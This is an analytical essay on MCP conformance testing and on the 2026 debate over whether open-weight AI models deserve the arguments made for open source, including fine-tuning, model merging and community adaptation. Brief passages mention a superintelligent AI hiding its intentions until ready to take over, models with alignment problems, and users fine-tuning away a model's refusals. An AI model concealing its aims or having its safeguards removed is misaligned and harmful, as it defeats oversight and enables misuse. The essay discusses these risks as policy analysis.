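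MCP requires one implementation and a test, rather than the two implementations required by the IETF's rule. The same person may write both the implementation and the test, and misread the specification the same way in both. The official kits provide some protection because different teams maintain them. By April 2025, Microsoft was maintaining the C# kit and JetBrains the Kotlin one.

The tests also determine each kit's tier. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a kit has to pass all the applicable tests for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, and it can lose its tier if it fails for four weeks in a row. In August 2026 the PHP kit was in Tier 3. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, the kit passed all 67 tests for servers but only 10 of 50 for clients, the parts of applications that connect to servers, mostly because it lacked the required login procedures. The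 kit is therefore probably good enough for a developer who wants to write a server in PHP.

A kit can get a perfect score on the official tests without following the whole specification. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript kits with the text and machine-readable rules of the November 2025 specification. Both kits passed all 42 official checks that applied to them, but the study confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. For example, the Python kit accepted 1001 in a field that must contain a number between 0 and 1. Most of the gaps involved malformed web addresses and similar format errors. The official tests missed them because the tests mainly send correct messages, and these faults appear only when a program receives an incorrect one.

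Sun and colleagues then sent malformed addresses to 32 public servers written in TypeScript, run by companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted a bad address in two descriptive fields. Of the 21 servers that handled requests for data, 15 rejected a request containing a malformed identifier, which suggests that many developers had added their own checks. None of this harmed anyone, but it shows how a flaw in shared code spreads to products whose makers never saw it. The 2026 rule may not prevent such flaws, because it doesn't apply to older parts of the protocol, and a numerical limit in the machine-readable rules may have no "must" sentence to trigger a test.

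### Which view of adoption MCP supports

Free code made the protocol easier to adopt. Sun and colleagues note that many servers rely on the official kits instead of implementing the protocol from scratch. The history of sessions also fits Raymond's view that use reveals problems a committee would miss. In April 2025 the protocol's creators expected AI applications to depend more on sessions, and they called the subject one of their most contentious. Fifteen months later they removed sessions from the protocol, after companies that ran servers at scale asked them to.

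Openness alone can't explain MCP's success, because OpenAPI, an older standard for describing web services, also had a public specification and plenty of free tools. Latent Space describes OpenAPI as the established option and MCP's most direct alternative. MCP's advantage was probably that its creators had designed it for AI applications, which matches Thaler and Aboba's conclusion that a protocol first has to meet a real need.

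Anthropic's sponsorship of MCP mattered most at the beginning. When only one application supported the protocol, it saved no work, so someone had to build for it without an immediate benefit. Anthropic did this by adding MCP to Claude's desktop application and writing the first servers. An unknown start-up could have published the same document and code, but it would have had no existing users to offer toolmakers. It is impossible to tell from a single case how much Anthropic's name helped beyond that.

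Anthropic could not force other companies to adopt MCP. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic, and when it adopted the protocol, every MCP server gained a way to reach them. OpenAI and Google both adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, so neutral ownership can't have persuaded them. They may have found an open licence sufficient, because it let them fork the protocol if Anthropic later steered it in its own favour.

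Anthropic stood to gain in much the same way as Microsoft and Intel did in West and Dedrick's account of the personal computer. It gave away the connectors but kept Claude proprietary. Anthropic sells access to Claude, which is more useful when it can reach more tools.

### The OpenAI-style interface

Another common interface spread without a standards process. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a format for sending a conversation to its chat models over the internet and receiving the reply. Thousands of programs came to use it. Developers of vLLM, Ollama, llama.cpp and other software for running open-weight models then copied the format so that those programs would work with their software too. DeepSeek did the same for its paid service, and Google and Anthropic offer compatible versions alongside their own formats. A programmer can often switch models by changing an internet address, an access key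 and the model name.

MCP's sponsor had to get the first companies to adopt the protocol before it was worth their effort. OpenAI's format did not have this problem, because the first company to copy it could immediately serve every program already written for it.

The drawback is that each imitator decides what "compatible" means. Suppose a program asks for a reply in a strict data format, and a server accepts the request but ignores that setting. The program may work for days before a badly formatted reply breaks it. Developers using MCP could look up the rule to see whose software was wrong, but those using a copied interface can only compare the server with OpenAI's, whose behaviour OpenAI may change for its own reasons. In March 2025 OpenAI launched a newer interface, the Responses API, and its imitators had to decide whether to copy that as well. Mozilla had objected to Web SQL largely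 because it, too, depended on the behaviour of one implementation.

### Why published weights are not a reference implementation

A reference implementation needs a specification to implement. The MCP specification, for example, defines what a valid tool call contains, so two programmers who disagree about whether a software development kit is correct can read the text and write a test to settle the matter. Supporters of open-weight models sometimes compare a published model to libpng, the reference implementation of the PNG image format, but a published model has no comparable specification.

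No standard specifies how a language model must answer when someone asks whether to take an umbrella to San Francisco. One model may say yes, another may say no, and a third may ask what time the person is leaving. If a laboratory releases new weights that produce different answers, people may prefer either version, but they can't call either one incorrect in the way that accepting 1001 is incorrect.

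Benchmarks are not a substitute for conformance tests. A benchmark measures how often a model correctly answers a set of questions with known answers. Two models that each score 80% can fail on entirely different questions and behave quite differently on other tasks. A software development kit that passed 80% of MCP's conformance tests would have known faults for its developers to fix, while a model that scored 80% on a benchmark might be the best available.

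Some developers publish specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, describes how the company wants its models to treat users and which requests they should refuse. It rules out certain answers but leaves almost everything else open, and nobody could build a particular model from it. When a model breaks one of these rules, OpenAI regards the model as faulty, and the model's weights do not determine what the document means.

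Parts of an open-weight release can serve as a reference. The architecture defines a calculation, so two inference programs given the same weights and input should produce the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. A programmer who adapts Qwen to a new kind of chip can check the result against Alibaba's own inference code. In the PNG example, the inference code corresponds to libpng and the weights to a picture. Anyone may copy or edit the picture, but it isn't a standard for other pictures.

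Publishing weights therefore can't make models interchangeable in the way that a standard can make the programs that implement it interchangeable. A company that replaces one PNG library with another expects the same image, but if it replaces one model with another, it has to test how the new one behaves.

### Changing models behind an open interface

When the foundation launched, Cloudflare's chief technology officer said that standards like MCP let people build AI agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in". This is largely true for connections to tools. A company that has connected 50 internal tools to one AI application through custom connectors would have to write 50 new ones to move to a competitor's application. With MCP it can keep its servers, provided that the new application supports the features they use. That condition matters because MCP servers can offer documents and prompt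 templates as well as tools. In April 2025, MCP's creators estimated that tool calls made up more than 95% of integrations, and they wished more applications supported the other features.

The company must also adjust its prompts, the instructions it has refined for the old model. Three studies from 2026 tested whether prompts tuned for one model help another:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt tuned for a different model changed accuracy by −1.4% compared with the recipient's own baseline.
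- *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested four models on programming tasks. Prompts made from a model's own work raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and prompts from other models raised it by 1.3.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found better transfer. Across 49 pairs of models solving chess puzzles, borrowed prompts helped in 31 cases, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two.

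A company that switches models should therefore expect to lose much of the benefit of its tuning, and sometimes all of it. It can tune again for the new model, and a better model may more than make up for the loss. But whichever protocol it uses, the company has to test its product again to find out.

The July 2026 revision also made MCP more dependent on model suppliers in one respect. A feature called sampling let a server request text from whichever model the user's application was running, so the server's developer didn't have to choose one. Few applications supported sampling, and one of MCP's creators had told Latent Space that more applications supporting it was "all I want". The MCP project has now deprecated the feature and advises developers to connect directly to a model provider, though existing servers can keep using sampling for at least a year. Developers who follow this advice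 can limit their dependence on a single provider by using the OpenAI-style interface, which many providers accept.

Open interfaces make it much easier to leave a supplier, which gives customers some bargaining power over prices and terms. They don't help a customer who wants to keep using a particular model. The developers of closed models regularly withdraw old versions, and a business that relied on one then has to move to another, even if the new one behaves differently. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it for as long as they have suitable hardware.

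## Four views on whether the case for open software covers open weights

One of the oldest arguments for open source software is that users are free to keep a copy, and it applies almost unchanged to downloaded weights. People disagree about whether the other arguments apply too, and this became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging it not to.

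Supporters of the letter see open weights as a continuation of open source. Several scholars and commentators reply that companies publish too little for the comparison to hold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the important question is what a model can do, whether or not it is open. Some researchers think developers should not publish the most capable models at all.

### Open weights as the next open source

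Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. They include Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta, as well as long-standing open source organisations such as the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and Red Hat. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that OpenAI signed later and reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open-weight models.

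The signatories begin with the 1980s, when, they write, the pioneers of open source challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories think the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI. They extend the argument to models by defining an open-weight model as one that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run", which is very close to the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms. On this reasoning, if people can do the same things with weights as with code, the same benefits ought to follow.

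Open software already offers most of the benefits described in the letter. A start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without training its own, and can use a small, cheap model for simple tasks. Rival companies can host and adapt the same model, which adds competition among cloud providers, chipmakers, application developers and the companies that train models. A customer can keep its data on its own machines without depending on one supplier.

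"Inspect" is probably the weakest word in the definition. Nobody can read weights line by line, so outsiders mostly have to learn about a model by running it and experimenting on it.

The signatories also concede, as supporters of open source seldom had to, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a released model is beyond its developer's control and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Released code is also beyond its developer's control. But when libpng's developers fix a serious bug, the makers of image viewers want the new version, whereas someone who has stripped a model's safeguards to misuse it does not want to restore them.

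The signatories still oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. The signatories compare this with security in open source software, where transparency proved safer than secrecy, and conclude that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to AI safety.

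Several policy writers agree with them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, and that American rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* reviews the main biosecurity worries, including that users can remove safeguards and that released weights spread irreversibly, and argues that they do not justify treating open models as threats.

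AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Governments would weigh the proven risks against the benefits and consider how certain the estimates are. Whoever proposes a restriction would have to produce the evidence for it.

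### What Meta has done since Zuckerberg's Linux comparison

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known comparison between open models and open source in 2024. Linux had started behind the closed versions of Unix and eventually replaced many of them, and he expected open models to overtake closed ones in the same way. He said that year that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). By July 2025, he was warning about the risks of superintelligence and saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

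In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. In an essay published with it, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). He also promised that an independent board would have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

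On 12 October Meta launched its most capable models, which are available through a paid interface and not as a download, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of the weights of a large but less advanced model. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says allow many developers to use it for free. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Yet Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

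Meta therefore still publishes capable models, but they are slightly behind its best. This weakens the comparison with Linux, whose developers do not withhold a better version.

### Weights without the data behind them

In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) accept that open weights are useful but think "open source" is the wrong name for them and prefer "open-access AI". They compared the licence of Llama 3.2, then Meta's newest model, with the Open Source Initiative's ten criteria. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, prohibited a list of uses, and changed its terms when somebody built the model into a product. Meta could have fixed these problems by editing the licence. But the criteria also require source code in the form that programmers would prefer to modify, and Nobel and colleagues argue that Llama failed this test because Meta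 had not published the training data.

Their larger argument is about how people develop software together. In an open source project, an outsider can submit a "pull request", a proposed change for the maintainers to merge into the official version. Intel and AMD regularly do this for Linux so that it works well on their chips, and other Linux users get their work for free. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models can't have an equivalent, because a contributor has to be able to predict what a change will do, and for a model that would mean understanding the training data and experimenting with it.

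Nobel and colleagues make a similar case about forks. Apple built Darwin, the open source system underneath macOS, partly from Berkeley's BSD code, and could change it however it liked because it had the source. Someone who fine-tunes a model can specialise it, but has to keep the original architecture and whatever the model learned from data they have never seen. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build something as good as Llama 3. When the developer publishes a better model, anyone who adapted the old one has to repeat the work on the new one.

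The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, returned to the subject on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares an open-weight model to a cake without its recipe. The buyer can add icing but can't change what went into the mixture. Marcus gives examples of what people can't do with weights alone:

- A developer who thinks a model would be safer without text from Reddit can't remove that text and train the model again.
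- A scientist can't measure how much of a model's output merely repeats its training data, or check whether the answers to a benchmark were in it.
- A regulator can't look for bias in the data, or for instructions relevant to biological weapons.

Marcus doesn't object to openness itself, and praises Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, and Nvidia's Nemotron, whose developers publish training data and recipes along with the weights. This criticism is therefore an argument for publishing more. The comparison with open source would be much stronger if more developers did so, though few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large model.

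The critics disagree about how much more is needed. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition accepts a detailed description of the training data instead of the data itself. A developer with only that description might be able to assemble something similar, but couldn't run Marcus's Reddit experiment on the actual model.

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that even publishing every file behind a model would be enough to create competition. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they grant that the most open systems let people examine, reuse and extend a model. But they argue that openness alone does not reduce the dominance of a few large companies, because developing and deploying AI at scale also takes computing power, data and labour that those companies control.

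Nobel and colleagues are less pessimistic. They call it "uncertain" how far the lessons of open source apply, but they expect some of the benefits to carry over. For instance, companies can build products cheaply around an open model, and researchers anywhere can probe it for dangerous behaviour. Nobel and colleagues also see an advantage in the limits they describe, because a model that is hard for honest developers to build on may be hard for criminals too.

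### Testing what a model can do

In the statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei sorts models by their capabilities and does not discuss the comparison with open source software. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. Amodei adds that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights.

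Amodei has two main fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. The other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Amodei thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones here, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

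Instead of a ban, Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei admits the tests would have to be global to be effective, but thinks China might cooperate to some extent because AI-assisted biological weapons would threaten it too.

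Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". But Amodei rejects the assertions that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending a population takes years even in the best case, which Amodei considers to be Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

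The signatories had not put either point so strongly. They wrote that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models, and that defenders need access to comparable models, but they did not claim that defenders would gain more than attackers. So the two sides are closer than Amodei's summary suggests, and they disagree mainly about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to find out whether a model is dangerous before release, when they can still change their minds.

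The same tests may produce different results for open and closed models. Two equally capable models might both contain the information needed to make a dangerous pathogen and both refuse to provide it. The closed model's developer can watch for suspicious requests and strengthen the refusals later, whereas anyone who downloads the open model can try to remove its refusals by fine-tuning. A sensible tester might therefore approve the closed model and reject the open one. Amodei seems to allow for this, since the statement says that testing should show whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. It also mentions promising research on training models in separable parts. But Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests.

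Some people outside the AI companies have proposed more detailed versions of this approach. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differ widely among developers, who have no common standard for deciding when to publish a model. They recommend a tiered system in which openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also describes a tiered system, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. In future, developers might give some weights only to verified users. Such a model would not be open by the usual definition, though its users could still run and fine-tune it on their own machines.

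Opponents dislike the bureaucracy this might involve. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, discusses this objection from David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. The DMV issues driving licences in America, where people often joke about its queues. Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. A closed model's developer can also spread the cost of a test over its paying customers, which a laboratory that gives its model away can't do. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would spare most small developers.

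### Keeping the most capable models unpublished

Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would probably pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of open-sourcing them, and that developers should not open-source those models, at least at first. They accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI up to that time, and they looked for other ways to get some of the same benefits, such as giving outside researchers controlled access. On this view, the comparison with software is a good guide only until models become that dangerous.

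The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio starts from a similar premise in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, saying that open-weight models speed up research, including safety research in Bengio's own group, and help share power. But once models have dangerous capabilities, developers can't keep bad actors from using them, because anyone with the weights can delete the code that enforces safety conditions or fine-tune the model. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that there is "no plan at all" for defending against many of the most serious risks from open models. It also criticises Amodei's long essay of early 2026 for never mentioning such models, an omission that the July statement partly repaired.

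The case depends heavily on publication being irreversible. A developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw it once it's published. As an invented example, suppose that publishing a safe model now rather than in a year is worth 10, that publishing a dangerous one does 300 more damage than good, and that a year of restricted use would reveal any danger. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Waiting loses 10 if the model is safe and saves 300 if it isn't, so waiting is better when 300*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 3.2%.

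The result depends on how much damage people could do without publication. If attackers could cause two-thirds of the 300 with other tools, publication adds only 100, and waiting is better only when *p* is above about 9.1%. Supporters of the letter tend to think the probability or the added damage is small. Amodei wants somebody to estimate both before each release. People who would withhold the most capable models think the danger from those models is already great enough to justify waiting.

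Few people campaign openly for this position in 2026. For the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to worries about AI risk, looked for the letter's leading opponents and found nobody who admitted to being one. Most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. A few had proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but they presented this as a side effect.

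### Scott Alexander's case against fighting for a ban now

Alexander thinks that open weights probably won't last but would not spend any effort on banning them now. In Alexander's view, only an open model can really belong to its user, and people who depend on closed ones may end up like "corporate serfs". But criminals can use open models too, and Alexander expects the harm to become obvious enough that governments will eventually step in.

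The argument for waiting is political. Alexander observes that the public resents even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster but demands drastic action after one happens. Safety advocates should therefore use their limited influence only on dangers where the first warning would come too late. A takeover by a superintelligent AI is one, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Open models are less worrying because the best closed models have been about six months ahead of them for several years. If the closed models were safe, people could use them during that time to prepare for open models that were equally capable.

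Alexander thinks crimes by people who use open models are different because they should start small. Hackers would do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would respond, long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, noting that the median death toll in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one, and that would be enough for a ban.

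Alexander also raises the strongest objection to this reasoning, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. Alexander thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent and more deadly, and that hacking will alarm governments in any case.

A ban would also come after the models that led to it had spread. It could stop new releases and keep businesses from hosting old models, but nobody could recall the existing copies, as the letter's signatories acknowledge. Alexander's plan works only if the models already in circulation by then can cause small disasters but not enormous ones.

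Alexander opposed OpenAI's plan to be open in 2016, when it seemed that anyone with a copy of an advanced AI could become a leading laboratory. One reason Alexander is now calm is that someone with a model's weights can use it but, Alexander says, can't "improve upon it". Nobel and colleagues complain about the same limitation.

### What each camp stands to gain

Every camp includes people with money at stake. The chipmakers and cloud companies that signed the letter profit when customers run models on their hardware, no matter who trained them, and many of the start-ups that signed get an expensive component for free. Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models but also publish smaller open ones. Not everyone at the signatories shares the letter's enthusiasm. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures,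 warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. The White House alleges that Moonshot developed Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's models, which would give Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. The Next Web calls the company's position coherent but "extremely convenient". Amodei replies that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been the goal. Limits on publishing the most capable models would help every company that sells closed ones. Organisations that warn about AI risk depend on donors who share their concern. Critics who want developers to publish more have less direct financial interest, but developers that already release their training data would gain if customers and regulators came to expect it.

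### Four questions that divide the views

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for less concentrated power, but much of it depends on four questions of fact.

1. Can outsiders change and improve a published model? Nobel and colleagues and Marcus think they can do so only to a limited extent. If people who have only the weights regularly make improvements that others build on, this objection loses much of its force, though a regulator still couldn't examine the training data. If they can't, the letter's signatories lose the argument that best explains the success of Linux, and have to rely on lower costs and greater control for customers.
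2. Does publication make a model safer for the people who use it? The signatories expect outsiders to find faults and develop safeguards, as they do for open source software. Evidence that these repairs reach the copies people actually run would answer the first of Amodei's two objections. If outsiders find faults that nobody can properly fix, the comparison with software security fails, even if publication does little harm to anyone else.
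3. Who pays for open models? Every benefit in the letter depends on somebody continuing to train expensive models and give them away. If many independent organisations can afford to, Widder, Whittaker and West's claim about concentrated power becomes less convincing. If only a few large companies can, users of open models depend on those companies' plans, and the signatories' promise of independence is worth less.
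4. How much does publication add to the harm that others can do? If it adds little even for the most capable models, there is no good reason to withhold them, mandatory tests would mostly confirm that they are safe to publish, and the disaster that Alexander expects may never come. If it adds a great deal for some models, the rule in AI Frontiers would itself permit restrictions, which would bring supporters of open weights close to Amodei. And if tests can't identify those models before release, Amodei would have a strong reason to join the people who want to keep the most capable models unpublished.

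## Whether outsiders can change and improve a published model

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them, and many people do. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than two million, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), and many are altered versions of a much smaller number of originals. Nobel and colleagues accept this but object that the improvements don't build up in one shared version the way improvements to Linux do.

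### A ten-line fix to Linux and a fix to a model

Suppose Linux crashes whenever a certain network card receives an empty message. A programmer who owns the card reads the code that operates it, finds a line that works only if the message has at least one byte, and adds ten lines that check the length first. The programmer compiles the new version, sends another empty message, and sees that Linux no longer crashes.

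The next step is to email a patch, a short file listing the lines to add and remove, to the people who maintain that part of Linux. They can see exactly what the patch changes. They might ask for a clearer comment before accepting it and passing it to Linus Torvalds, who merges it into the main version. Every later release then contains the fix, so everyone who owns the card benefits.

Suppose that an open-weight model with 8 billion weights treats every pint in a recipe as an American pint of 473 millilitres, even when the recipe is British and means 568. There is no line of code to correct, so someone who notices the mistake might collect a thousand British recipes with the right conversions and fine-tune the model on them. This produces a new file in which billions of weights may differ slightly from the old ones. A reviewer who compared the two files might find that one weight had changed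 from 0.01374 to 0.01371, but would have no idea how that affects the model's handling of pints or anything else.

The reviewer can still read the recipes and test the new model. But tests cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask, so they could miss it if the fine-tuning made the model use British pints in American recipes or made its French slightly worse. Linux reviewers miss bugs too, and a short patch can have surprising effects elsewhere, but reviewers can usually trace those effects through the code.

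The model's developer is unlikely to adopt an outsider's weights, however good the test results are. It might add the thousand recipes to the training data for its next model, which is probably the closest most model developers come to accepting a pull request. The contributor then has to wait for that model's release, and can't tell whether it was trained on the recipes unless the developer publishes the training data.

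### Why two fine-tuned versions do not combine

Two Linux patches that change different files usually combine without trouble. Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, applies one and then the other. If both change the same lines, Git reports a conflict and a person resolves it. A model has no separate files for different subjects or skills, because a large share of its weights contributes to every answer.

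When two people improve a model separately, combining their changes can produce wrong answers. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, both set to 1. An input of 10 gives 10, but the correct answer is 20. One person fixes this by raising the first weight to 2, and another by raising the second weight to 2. Each version now gives 20. If a maintainer applies both changes, the model gives 40. If the maintainer averages the two versions, both weights become 1.5 and the model gives 22.5, which is closer but still wrong.

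Averaging has another drawback when people want different things. If one person's fine-tuning raises a weight by 0.04 and nine other people's fine-tuning doesn't change it, the average raises it by only 0.004, which may be too little to fix anything. If two people push the same weight in opposite directions, their changes can cancel out.

A fine-tuned model also misses the improvements in the next release. Laboratories often train a new generation from fresh random numbers, so its weights don't correspond to those in the old model, and changes made by fine-tuning can't be copied across. Companies that keep private patches to Linux also have to adapt them to each new version, but they can avoid this work by getting the patches accepted into the main version.

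Fine-tuning can carry over to a new release if its weights are closely related to those of the previous one. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that applying the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of Llama 3 could improve the next version. Otherwise the contributor has to fine-tune again, so the thousand recipes are more useful in the long run than the weights they produced.

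### Add-on files, averaging and Colin Raffel's proposal

Many people who fine-tune models don't change the original weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2021, trains a small file of additions instead. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, and a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA represents the changes to this table with two thin tables, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of changes, but together they hold only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the original table.

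These files are easy to share and remove, and one copy of a model can serve many customers with a different file for each. But nobody can read them either. Each works properly only with the model its author trained it for, and two files used at once can interfere with each other, like the two changes to the toy model.

Averaging works better than the toy model suggests, particularly when all the versions started from the same model. In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition model many times for the same task, with different training settings. The average of several versions was often more accurate than the best single one and took no more computation to run.

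Combining models fine-tuned for different tasks is harder. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav and colleagues, 2024) merged up to eight models at a time, in sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. Merging worked better with larger models and with a base model that already followed instructions well. Merging eight large models often produced a model that did better on unfamiliar tasks than one trained on all eight tasks together. This is encouraging, but one team made all the models from the same base. A maintainer receiving changes from strangers would also have to worry about poor or malicious ones.

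The computer scientist Colin Raffel proposed a way to handle such contributions in the 2021 essay *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*. Contributors would send small updates that change only part of a model. Maintainers would test each one automatically, merge those that passed, and number each new version so that users could tell whether it would still work with their software. Raffel also wanted models made of separate modules, so that a change to one would be less likely to disturb the others. Raffel and colleagues later built Git-Theta, an extension that lets Git track changes to weights and merge them, for example by averaging.

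The main open-weight developers still train each release themselves. FlexOlmo, from the research institute Ai2, may be the closest thing to Raffel's modules. Each participant trains a module on its own data, alongside a fixed copy of a shared public model, and the finished system combines the modules. A participant can later withdraw its module without anyone retraining the rest. In Ai2's 2025 experiments, adding modules improved the public model's average score by 41%. In July 2026 Ai2 reported that an outside project, Danish Foundation Models, was using FlexOlmo as the basis for a more efficient system called FlexMoRE.

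### How people on r/LocalLLaMA adapt models

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, and chose the most-discussed posts from 23 of those topics. One researcher then read the threads and labelled recurring themes, which the team discussed in regular meetings. The paper gives two sizes for the final sample: 134 posts with 2,270 comments, and 124 posts with 14,813 comments. The sample consists of popular threads among enthusiasts, so it can show how some people adapt models but not how common each practice is.

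Projects on the forum often began with something useful but unfinished. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and the method behind it, but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. They also published compressed copies for people with weaker hardware. In another case, one member measured how much quality a model lost under different kinds of compression, and others added their own results, which made everyone more confident in the findings.

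The volunteers who extended WizardVicunaLM did collaborate, but they repeated a published method and got several separate models instead of merging their changes into a common set of weights.

Collaboration on software was much more like Linux development. Members relied heavily on llama.cpp, an open source program for running models on ordinary computers. When its updates kept breaking people's setups, an experienced member made a fork, KoboldCpp, that was meant to be more stable. Members also backed a standard file format for models, GGUF, to stop the same problem from happening again. Lee and colleagues found that members especially valued tools that worked with many models. Earlier research they cite describes users as "nomadic", moving to each new model as it beats the last, so work on a single model soon loses its value.

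Members also spent a lot of time on chores the original developers could have done, such as making a new model work with popular software and checking its compressed versions. Lee and colleagues think that if developers did this before release, volunteers would be free to do more inventive work.

Most altered models probably have few users. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative. Some of the 200 may be outsiders' versions, but most people probably get whatever a few developers chose to put into their models.

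### Whether a model's source is its weights or its data

Forum members disagreed about what counts as a model's source code, meaning the form programmers would prefer to modify. Some said that a model is open source only if people can rebuild it from published code and data. Others thought open inference code was enough. They compared the weights to a program's icons, which users may replace but which open source licences have never required to be rebuildable. A third group cared less about the term. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless", because so few people could afford to train with it.

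Some people argue that weights should count as source because outsiders can use them to change a model. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes good management of open source, record the argument that thousands of altered Llama models have new capabilities, although Meta never published its training code. The Open Source Initiative replies that weights alone limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning".

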